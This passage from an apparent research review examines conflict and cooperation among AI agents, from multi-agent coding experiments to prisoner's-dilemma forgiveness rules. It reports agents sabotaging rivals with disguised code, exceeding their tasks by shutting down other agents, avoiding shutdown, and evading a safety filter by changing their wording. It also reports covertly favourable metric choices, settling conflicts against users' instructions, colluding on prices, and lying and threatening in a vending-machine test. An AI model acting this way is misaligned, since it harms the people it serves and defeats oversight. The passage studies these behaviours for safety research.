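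In separate sets of games, the escalation rate was 10.9% with a prompt emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 28.6% with a prompt about an American takeover, and 10.7% with neither. Adl and Williams report that the legal prompt also reduced escalation, but it may have had no effect, since the rate was about the same without either prompt. To show that it counteracts the takeover prompt, the researchers would have to compare games that used both prompts with games that used only the takeover prompt.

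Elbaum and Panter gave all eight countries the same settings in each run, so their results show what happens when every side becomes more restrained at once. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. In a real dispute, a user can usually change the prompt of only one agent, and GPT-5.2's losses to Claude and Gemini suggest that an agent can do badly if it is the only one showing restraint.

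## Conflict between agents in shared software and in negotiation

Every model in the wargames had a rival. Agents doing ordinary work are often not assigned one, but their tasks can still conflict, for instance when two users want incompatible changes to the same program. These cases show more clearly how hostility starts, because neither agent is hostile at first.

### Three agents and one backend

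Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each worked on their own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a backend, the behind-the-scenes part of an online service, written in Python. Each copy was told to migrate the backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, none had been told about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

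The agents could interfere with one another just by doing their jobs. If one agent deployed a Rust version and another replaced it with a TypeScript version, the first would find its work gone. Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', more aggressively as the run went on. They automatically shut down rivals' programs, cut off rivals' access, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. With three agents, this disguise could also turn two victims against each other.

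Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent won by shutting the others out |
| **Passivity** | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part |
| **Truce** | All the agents agreed on a settlement, by standing down or in some other way |
| **Not settled** | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

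The 98% describes only how the runs ended. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before settling the conflict. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the run ended in a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

### What the truces consisted of

Truces formed when agents recognised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions rather than acting out of hostility. In many of these runs, the agents left written apologies for the others to find, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised. Because the agents did several of these things together, the runs can't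 show whether an apology alone would have worked, but other experiments have tested this separately.

Anthropic suspects that the models differed partly in how consistently they considered what others wanted and how others would react. It blames the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to do this. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on reading the agents' reasoning after the fact. An agent might decide to stop fighting for some other reason and then describe its rivals more charitably. A direct test would be to tell some agents at the outset that their rivals had conflicting instructions, and see whether they fought less than the others.

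In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language, with the winner keeping the backend. The Rust agent privately expected to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded.

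The tournament ended the conflict, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal those users had never agreed to. Calling in a human lets someone who may have the authority to decide make the choice. Anthropic's figures count both as truces, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that users got what they wanted or were even consulted.

### When copies of one model act alike

All three agents in each run were copies of one model, and copies in similar situations tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate during the game all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their scores. Anthropic does not give the payoffs or the number of rounds.

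An agent that plans a surprise defection expects 5 points, but if its partner is a copy with the same plan, both defect and each gets 1. This isn't retaliation, because neither agent defected in response to the other. Two tit-for-tat players would then keep defecting, while two win-stay-lose-shift players would go back to cooperating.

Similarity can also help agents cooperate. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the rest but all would earn more if nobody did. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This cooperation benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

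Copies of Mythos 5 may have reached truces easily because each could expect the others to reason as it did. The 98% figure might not hold for a group of agents from different companies.

### How much of the fight was retaliation

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can unfold but not how often one will occur, and its 98% truce rate is not an estimate of how often conflicts in real use would end in a truce.

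The available evidence suggests that such conflicts are rare in real use. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes finding one while monitoring its internal traffic. Agents working on maths problems had accidentally started in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, using disguises, decoys and automated scripts.

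Nobody had given these agents contradictory instructions, so agents can fight over shared resources even when their tasks are compatible. Some of them mistakenly thought an automatic safety filter was stopping their programs because of certain words in their reasoning. They changed their vocabulary to defend themselves, rather than retaliating against the agents that had harmed them.

Agents doing incompatible work can also fail without fighting each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of coding agents tasks that required conflicting changes to the same code. Unlike the three migrations, each pair of tasks had a solution that satisfied both users. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks found such a solution 62% of the time. When two agents worked unaware of each other and the researchers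 merged their code, both tasks succeeded only 16% of the time.

These agents worked on separate copies of the code, so neither could damage the other's work. When agents worked in parallel on conflicting tasks, 58% of the failures were cases in which each agent's code passed its own tests but no merge of the two passed both sets. Joint success rose to 26% when Opus 4.8 agents were told about each other, but the increase could be due to chance. The best of four ways of exchanging messages raised it to 32%.

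When the two agents instead took turns on the same copy, joint success was 54%. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 15% of handovers when it could not see the edit history and 30% when it could. In runs where each agent had two turns, an agent redid earlier work in 15% of runs without the history and 39% with it.

The transcripts suggest that agents often undid a predecessor's edits because they compared them with their own task and saw them as failed attempts at it, although the repeated undoing can look like retaliation. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. More information about the past made the conflict worse, just as long histories made models less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

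Incompatible instructions are therefore enough to explain how the conflict over the backend started. They could also have kept it going without any hostility, as each agent reinstalled its own version whenever it disappeared. They might explain some of the lockouts too, because removing rivals' access is an effective way to keep a new version in place. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access to stop the interference rather than to punish them. It wrote that doing so might harm real colleagues, but that the alternative could be an endless series of replacements that left the service unusable.

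But incompatible instructions are only part of the explanation, because models given the same kind of task reached very different outcomes. How an agent interprets and responds to interference must also matter. The disguised code and growing aggression are consistent with retaliation, though Anthropic did not measure how much of each agent's sabotage was a response to a rival's.

Testing an agent against a scripted rival could separate sabotage meant to complete a task from sabotage meant to retaliate. In one version, the rival would keep reinstalling its own language but never attack. In another, it would also attack once. Sabotage in the first version would come from pursuing the task, and any additional sabotage after the attack in the second would measure retaliation.

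Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, places more emphasis on agents' pursuit of their goals. He describes the three agents as having only slightly different goals and warns that overeager agents could turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict. Making agents more accommodating isn't enough, because they also need to resist exploitation and avoid colluding against the people they work for.

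Training an agent to resist exploitation can make it more aggressive. Anderson cites Claude's behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, for which the company left that training out.

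### Bargaining over a shared road

Negotiation makes some of these responses easier to measure, because each side states its demand as a number. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) had two agents bargain over shares of a road, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other human-driven ones. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

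In each round, the agents took turns claiming a share of the road and sending a message. They agreed if their claims totaled no more than 100% at the end of a round. Each round of delay reduced the value of an agreement by 10%. If they still disagreed after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic, worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its first-round value.

The two sides' interests conflicted, but both could gain by agreeing. Any first-round deal that gave each side more than 66% of its proportional share was better for both than a breakdown. In the conflict over the backend, by contrast, at most one agent could complete its migration.

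Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 negotiations, of which 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down. They had Gemma 3 12B label each message with one of six attitudes: acknowledging the other side's point, giving evidence, ignoring the point, dismissing it, pressing the other side to change its position, or threatening it. Threats were too rare to analyse, so the experiment can't show how threats work in bargaining. They also caution that the labels may contain errors.

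An exchange counted as "conflict escalation" if one agent pushed or dismissed the other, and the other responded by raising its own claim. This happened at least once in all 330 breakdowns but in only 20 of the 750 agreements (2.7%). Much of the gap comes from how long the negotiations lasted, so it is weaker evidence that confrontation makes negotiations fail than it first appears.

An agent can't raise its claim in the first round, because it has no earlier claim to raise. Zhou and colleagues analysed 4,958 turns. The 330 breakdowns took 10 turns each, or 3,300 turns, which leaves 1,658 for the 750 agreements. The first rounds of those agreements took two turns each, or 1,500 turns, so only 158 turns, or 79 rounds, remain. At most 79 agreements therefore lasted beyond the first round, and the other 671 or more had no opportunity to escalate. Among agreements that went past the first round,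 the escalation rate was at least 20 in 79, or 25%.

Breakdowns also gave agents more opportunities to raise their claims, with eight such turns compared with two in an agreement reached in round 2. If escalation is equally likely on every turn and occurs in 25% of negotiations with two such turns, it should occur in about 68% of those with eight. The number of turns could therefore explain much of the difference between 2.7% and 100%, though probably not all of it.

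The definition also accounts for part of the result. The two claims must come down to a total of 100% for an agreement, so a higher claim directly makes agreement less likely. Raising claims is therefore part of a breakdown as well as something that precedes it.

When one agent pushed, the other raised its claims 67% of the time in negotiations that broke down, compared with 42% in those that ended in agreement. It pushed back with hostile language about equally often in both, 42% and 43% of the time respectively.

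Friendly exchanges, in which one agent gave evidence or acknowledged the other's point and the other responded with an acknowledgement, occurred in 49.5% of agreements and 19.7% of breakdowns. This association is harder to put down to length, because agreements were mostly much shorter and had fewer opportunities for such exchanges. But the agents' instructions could still explain it. Aggressive agents had orders to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other side's expense, while fair agents aimed for a division that suited both. The reported agreement rates imply these numbers of breakdowns:

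| Agents' instructions | Breakdowns |
|---|---|
| **Both aggressive** | 187 of 270 (69%) |
| **Only the human-driven side fair** | 101 of 270 (37%) |
| **Only the self-driving side fair** | 41 of 270 (15%) |
| **Both fair** | 1 of 270 (under 1%) |

Agents instructed to be aggressive can send harsh messages, claim more and fail to reach a deal even if neither reacts to the other's tone. The instructions are therefore a better-supported explanation than reciprocity for most of the breakdowns. Breakdowns were less common when one agent was fair, which shows that a single accommodating side can prevent many of them, although it may do so by accepting a smaller share. To measure the effect of confrontation itself, researchers could script one agent's claims and randomly make its messages friendly or hostile.

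Zhou and colleagues describe one negotiation that broke down between two agents with aggressive instructions. The self-driving side lowered its claim by five percentage points each round, from 85% to 65%, while the human-driven side raised its claim from 30% to 50%, so the total stayed at 115% throughout. Because the self-driving side never raised its claim, the "conflict escalation" recorded in this negotiation must have been the human-driven side demanding more after a confrontational message that came with a concession.

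In its private notes, the human-driven side called the cut to 70% a stalling tactic. If it had returned to its opening claim of 30% in that round, the two sides would have agreed, and its share would have been worth about 22% of the road (0.30 × 0.9³). Instead, the negotiation broke down and it got a share worth about 15%.

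## Forgiveness and its price

An agent can end a retaliation loop by not retaliating against a single defection. If it forgives too readily, its partner can gain by defecting on purpose, much as Claude and Gemini benefited from GPT-5.2's restraint in the nuclear wargame. Game theorists have therefore looked for rules under which an agent forgives often enough to repair mistakes but not so often that it rewards exploitation.

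Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage that errors do to tit-for-tat, without inviting exploitation. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) later ran a computer tournament with noise, in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly and strategies that cooperated more than their partners did well.

### Four ways to recover from a mistake

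*Tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Generous tit-for-tat* always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability q, here 1/3. Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, a player that defects without provocation is at fault until it next cooperates. Its partner punishes it until then, and the player at fault does not retaliate. Win-stay-lose-shift, as before, changes its move after earning 1 or 0 points.

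In the table below, two players following the same rule cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 3. Each cell gives A's move and then B's. The last two columns compare each player's total with what that player would have earned from uninterrupted cooperation.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rounds to recover | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | D C | C D | D C | C D | never | −0.5 a round | −0.5 a round |
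| **Tit-for-two-tats** | D C | C C | C C | C C | 1 | +2 | −3 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** (one possible run) | D C | C D | D C | C C | 3 on average | 0 on average | −3 on average |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | D C | C D | C C | C C | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | D C | D D | C C | C C | 2 | 0 | −5 |

Two generous tit-for-tat players take three rounds on average to restore mutual cooperation after a mistaken defection. In each round until then, exactly one player has just seen the other defect, and it forgives with probability q = 1/3. The other player has just seen cooperation, so it cooperates. Each round therefore has a 1/3 chance of restoring mutual cooperation, which takes 1/q = 3 rounds on average if no further errors occur. If errors keep occurring in 1% of moves, two generous players still average 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two ordinary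 tit-for-tat players.

Tit-for-two-tats recovers fastest, but A comes out 2 points ahead and so has a reason to defect on purpose. A partner that defects every other round would average 4 points per round and leave the forgiving player with 1.5.

Win-stay-lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers after one round of mutual defection. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. But the victim of a defection loses more points than under the other rules. Against a partner that always defects, Pavlov keeps switching back to cooperation and averages 0.5 points per round, while the defector averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, even a single deliberate defection against Pavlov gains the defector slightly more points than cooperating if the game has any chance of ending.

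Under contrite tit-for-tat, the two players lose the same amount, and a permanent defector gains nothing after the first round. But both players must agree on who was at fault. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, B punishes A, and A sees an unprovoked attack. They then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. A language-model agent with a full log could check who defected first, but the DeepSeek model described earlier identified its own first defection and still misread the retaliation.

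Contrition helps only when the contrite player made the mistake. If its partner plays plain tit-for-tat and defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes the defection, the partner retaliates, and the two keep taking turns retaliating. A generous player can end this cycle no matter who started it, but against plain tit-for-tat it gets a chance to forgive only every other round and needs five or six rounds on average.

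This probably explains some of the results in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which used tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players that had not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay-lose-shift was not robust.

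### The largest safe generosity

How often can a player forgive before its partner does better by defecting? The answer for a long game is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term concerns occasional defection. A partner that defects once gains T − R = 2 points. In the next round it cooperates, but with probability 1 − q it meets retaliation and loses R − S = 3 points. The partner gains nothing on average by defecting as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. This is why A broke even in the table.

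The second term covers a partner that always defects. Such a partner gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. This exceeds the 3 points from cooperation only if q is above 1/2. The first term sets the lower limit, so the largest safe generosity is 1/3.

Forgiveness must be rarer in shorter games, because punishment comes a round after the defection and the game may end first. The first condition becomes 3δ(1 − q) ≥ 2, so the limit on q is 33% at δ = 0.99, 26% at δ = 0.9 and only 5% at δ = 0.7. At δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat only just deters defection, the limit is zero.

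Nowak and Sigmund arrived at the same figure in a 1992 simulation. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) describes the simulation and analyses it mathematically. The simulation started with 99 random rules that responded only to the partner's last move, plus one close to tit-for-tat, and let higher-scoring rules spread. Rules close to always defect took over at first. Then the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread, and much later a generous rule drove out all the others. Of the 100 rules, it was the closest to always answering cooperation with cooperation and forgiving a third of defections.

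Generosity spread only after a stricter rule had eliminated the defectors. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that a simplified version with three rules can end the same way. With these payoffs, players who forgive more than the limit may still survive, but only alongside stricter ones.

Forgiving rules seldom outscore their partners. In a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, generous tit-for-tat came second in average score but 18th in number of wins, according to Axelrod-Python's *overview of strategies*, the documentation of a software library for such tournaments.

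### When forgiving is worth the cost

A safe level of generosity removes a partner's incentive to defect, but some partners defect regardless. Against a partner that always defects, a player who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 points a round, while the defector gets 2.33. If the player used tit-for-tat instead, both would average 1.

Whether forgiving pays therefore depends on how common errors and exploiters are. Suppose games last 100 rounds on average and a player cannot tell its partners apart. Some always defect, and the rest play tit-for-tat. The table compares forgiving 30% of defections with plain tit-for-tat, in points per round:

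| Error rate | Gain with a tit-for-tat partner | Loss with a permanent defector | Forgiving pays if defectors make up less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3% |

A generous player loses about as much to a defector whether or not anyone makes mistakes, because it keeps forgiving the defector either way. Forgiveness gains it almost nothing when errors are so rare that most games contain none.

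A player can lose less by forgiving if it stops forgiving partners that exploit it. Borufsen's program did this in Axelrod's second tournament. According to Knight and colleagues, it checks every 25 rounds how often its partner has cooperated, and switches to defecting if the partner looks random or highly uncooperative. A language-model agent could use its log to do something similar, but the fixed rules in the table cannot.

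The right level of forgiveness is harder to find when an agent deals with several partners at once. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models crosstalk, in which a player's experience with one partner affects how they treat another. With more crosstalk or more partners per player, a group has to be less generous to resist a single player who always defects. The level of generosity that gives cooperators their largest advantage over the defector first rises with crosstalk and then falls. An agent that keeps one shared memory for many partners could plausibly have this problem.

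### Forgiving when players take turns

Moving in turn removes win-stay-lose-shift's ability to repair mistakes but gives that ability to Forgiver, a strategy that retaliates once and then cooperates whatever the partner does. In Zagorsky and colleagues' turn-taking game, two Forgivers return to cooperation within three rounds. Player A defects by mistake, and player B defects in reply. A does not detect its own mistake, so it retaliates against B's defection. Each has now retaliated once, so B cooperates, and then A does too.

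In the simulation described earlier, with a 5% error rate, two Forgivers averaged 174.8 points, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players and 106.5 for two win-stay-lose-shift players. But Forgiver did badly against a permanent defector, scoring −36.1 points to the defector's 148.4. Against the same defector, tit-for-tat scored 5.1 points and the defector scored only 24.8.

A lone defector among Forgivers still does worse than they do, scoring 148.4 to their 174.8. Zagorsky and colleagues let 26 simple rules compete from 10,000 random starting mixtures. When cooperation gave the partner 3 points, a group of rules dominated by Forgiver took over in 77% of them. That share rose with the benefit to the partner, from 33% at 2 points to 93% at 5.

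Errors have two opposing effects here. They create the loops that forgiveness ends, but they also make it harder for Forgivers to keep defectors out. In a game without end, a permanent defector cannot invade if the ratio of the benefit b to the cost c satisfies

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The required ratio is about 2 when errors are very rare, 2.28 at a 5% error rate and 2.61 at 10%. Forgiving is also a bad strategy in a population already full of exploiters, whatever the ratio.

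### How noise affects the strategies that models write

Noise, or random errors in moves, hurt cooperative strategies written by language models. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each kind for each of three prompts. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite move.

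The default prompt used the language of game theory. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. When two cooperative strategies by the same model met, they averaged these points per round:

| | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o**, default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| **GPT-4o**, prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
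| **GPT-4o**, refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |

The classic rules show how much of this loss was avoidable. With 10% noise, two players who always try to cooperate average 2.89 points. Two generous players who forgive a third of defections average 2.74, two win-stay-lose-shift players 2.60, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. So GPT-4o's strategies recovered about as well as the forgiving rules. Claude's strategies did worse than tit-for-tat under two of the prompts, so most of their loss came from how they reacted to errors.

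The prose prompt largely fixed this. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood accidental harm better in a realistic situation. Similarly, GPT-4 forgave once Akata and colleagues told it that partners can make mistakes. But Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies also became nearly indistinguishable with the prose prompt, so the prompt may just have made all the strategies more alike.

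Cooperative strategies still outscored aggressive ones under noise, though by a smaller margin than without it. To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players, four with each of three attitudes. At each step, a copy of one player, more often a high scorer, replaced a randomly chosen player, until only one attitude remained. By chance alone, that would be the aggressive attitude in one third of simulations.

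Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the share of runs in which aggressive players took over, first without noise and then with it:

| | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14% → 16% | 13% → 23% | 19% → 28% |
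| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% → 15% | 14% → 17% | 16% → 37% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% → 24% | 5% → 28% | 23% → 29% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% → 20% | 24% → 40% | 21% → 36% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% → 31% | 19% → 36% | 27% → 32% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 2% → 14% | 12% → 31% | 4% → 25% |

Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all 18 cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that it masks aggression, because a player can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. A simpler explanation, based on the payoffs, is that noise seems mainly to have made cooperation less advantageous rather than made aggression advantageous. With the default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned about 60% as much as its cooperative ones without noise and 80% with it. For GPT-4o, the figure rose only from 82% to 85%, and takeovers hardly increased. Even with noise, aggressive players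 in most cases took over no more often than chance would predict.

Noise was more damaging when eight of the 12 starting players were aggressive. Without noise, the newer models' aggressive strategies took over in 12% to 65% of runs, always less than the 67% expected by chance. Noise raised that range to 52% to 77%.

It isn't clear that newer models write more forgiving strategies. Noise reduced cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that the difference could easily be due to chance. The results rest on one set of 75 strategies per model and prompt. Each newer model turned its own descriptions into code, so some differences between models may come from how they wrote the code rather than from the strategies they described.

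An agent that chooses each move can reconsider its rule during a match, unlike a written program. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives one example from a game in which two players choose quantities, much like competing firms. Under joint restraint, each player chose 3.75. When the researchers raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625 for a round, the language-model agent responded with 5, an increase two-thirds as large. The opponent then dropped to 2.5, and the agent immediately returned to 3.75. Because the opponent had conceded by going below 3.75, the example doesn't show whether simply returning to 3.75 would have been enough to bring the agent back.

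### Partners that extort

A permanent defector is easy to recognise, but an extortionate partner cooperates often enough to make giving in worthwhile while keeping most of the gains for itself. One such program never cooperates in the first round or after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, the program cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if it defected.

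A player who always cooperates with this extortioner averages 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. The extortioner's gain over the 1 point each would get from mutual defection is three times the cooperator's. Extortion fails against tit-for-tat because both players end up defecting and get 1 point each. A player who forgives a third of defections averages 1.56, and the extortioner averages 2.68. The forgiving player does better than it would with tit-for-tat, but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. The extortioner would get 3 by cooperating fully with this player, so this level of forgiveness doesn't reward extortion.

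Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether language models treat generous and extortionate partners differently. Five small open models played 30-round games against two extortionate programs and two generous ones, which opened with cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. The prompt stated the number of rounds and told the models to maximise their total score. The table shows how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs, and how much less it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, both in percentage points:

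| | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 8B** | 53 | 93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 7B** | 33 | 47 |
| **Olmo 3 7B Think** | 2 | 9 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 7 | 14 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −12 | −28 |

The first three are reasoning models, and two of them clearly told the partners apart. Llama cooperated more with extortioners and after being exploited. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and treat it as a failure.

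That judgement depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. The extortioners were programs whose strategies could not change, so apart from the last round, full cooperation earned the most against both kinds of partner. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly would have scored close to zero in the first column. Refusing to cooperate would make sense if it might persuade an extortioner to change. A large drop after exploitation isn't always better either. Tit-for-tat would score 100 in the second column and generous tit-for-tat about 67, so Qwen's score of 93 suggests that it forgave very little.

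One cause appears in Qwen's written reasoning, which treated the partner's probability of cooperating as fixed, calculated that defecting would therefore always earn more in the current round, and ignored the effect of Qwen's move on the partner's next one. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then rose from 53 to 80 points, mainly because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder barely changed Llama's gap, which went from −12 to −10.

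The researchers also prompted models to be forgiving by treating occasional defections as mistakes, punishing them briefly and then trying to cooperate again. Five copies of one model played ten-round games in pairs, with the prompt given to none, two or all five of them. When two copies had the prompt, cooperation among the other three rose by about 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, barely changed for Olmo, and fell by about 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma.

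Forgiving copies also cooperated less in these mixed groups than in groups where all five agents had the forgiving prompt, by 4 points for Qwen and as much as 24 for Gemma. The experiment did not add random errors, so there were few accidents to forgive. The results show that a forgiving agent can lead some partners to cooperate more and others to cooperate less.

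## Messages that announce cooperation

A forgiving agent shows that it wants to cooperate by tolerating a defection. It would lose less by saying so in advance. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and the message binds no one. Whether an agent should believe such a message depends on what the sender would gain by lying.

### When a promise is worth believing

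In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans to defect gets 5 points if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects. It has at least as much reason as an honest player to want its partner to cooperate, so both will say "I will cooperate". The message then carries no information, and the partner should ignore it.

In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too, but a bad one otherwise. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

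A player who expects its partner to cooperate in this game does best by cooperating too, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the partner cooperates with a probability above 1/3, so a message only has to raise the player's estimate past that point. A player who plans to defect out of caution still has some reason to promise cooperation, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if its partner cooperates. But if it expects its partner to believe the promise, it does better by keeping it.

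Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose both players choose at the start between tit-for-tat and always defect, and δ is 0.7. The first player's expected totals are then:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 2.3 |
| **Always defect** | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Tit-for-tat is the better choice if the partner is more than 27% likely to play it too. At δ = 0.4, permanent defection against tit-for-tat earns 5.7 points, compared with 5 for steady cooperation, so a promise to cooperate is again worthless.

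Messages could also help two tit-for-tat players escape mutual defection. If only one of them tries cooperating, they start taking turns defecting, but if they agree to cooperate in the same round, they go back to earning 3 points each.

### Messages that arrive too late to matter

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with a one-sided attack best for the attacker and worst for the victim. The game ended after any attack or after ten periods, a limit the agents didn't know about. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played four versions of the game 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

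War broke out in 65% of the baseline games, but in only 42.5% when agents could send public messages. The reported averages imply that the share fell from 90% to 50% for Gemini and from 75% to 30% for GPT-5 Mini, but only from 95% to 90% for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked in either version. War was more common than in the baseline when there were three agents (81.3%), and it broke out in every game when the agents knew that there would be ten periods.

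Wars fell from 52 in the baseline to 34 with messages, but it is hard to attribute this drop to what the messages said. Agents wrote each message together with their move, and the other agent saw it only in later periods. The whole drop was in wars that began in the first period, before any agent had read a message. There were 51 of these in the baseline and 33 with messages. Only one war began later in each version.

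Some other feature of the version with messages must therefore explain the difference. Agents were asked to write a message in every version, so writing one can't be the explanation, but only in this version did they know that the other side would read it. An agent might hold back in the first period because it expects to be able to talk later, or the mention of communication might make cooperation seem appropriate. Telling agents about a channel but delivering no messages would show how much of the effect occurs without them.

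Chupilkin also concludes that communication was especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, because simultaneous attacks fell from 27 in the baseline to 7 with messages, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. Much of this follows from agents attacking less often, since a simultaneous attack needs two attackers. If the two agents decided independently at the models' war rates, there would be about 26 attacks of each kind in the baseline, and about 12 simultaneous and 22 one-sided attacks with messages.

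The experiment also can't show whether messages end retaliation, because the game ended at the first attack, before any agent could retaliate. The agents mostly said they attacked to pre-empt an attack. GPT-5 argued that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff.

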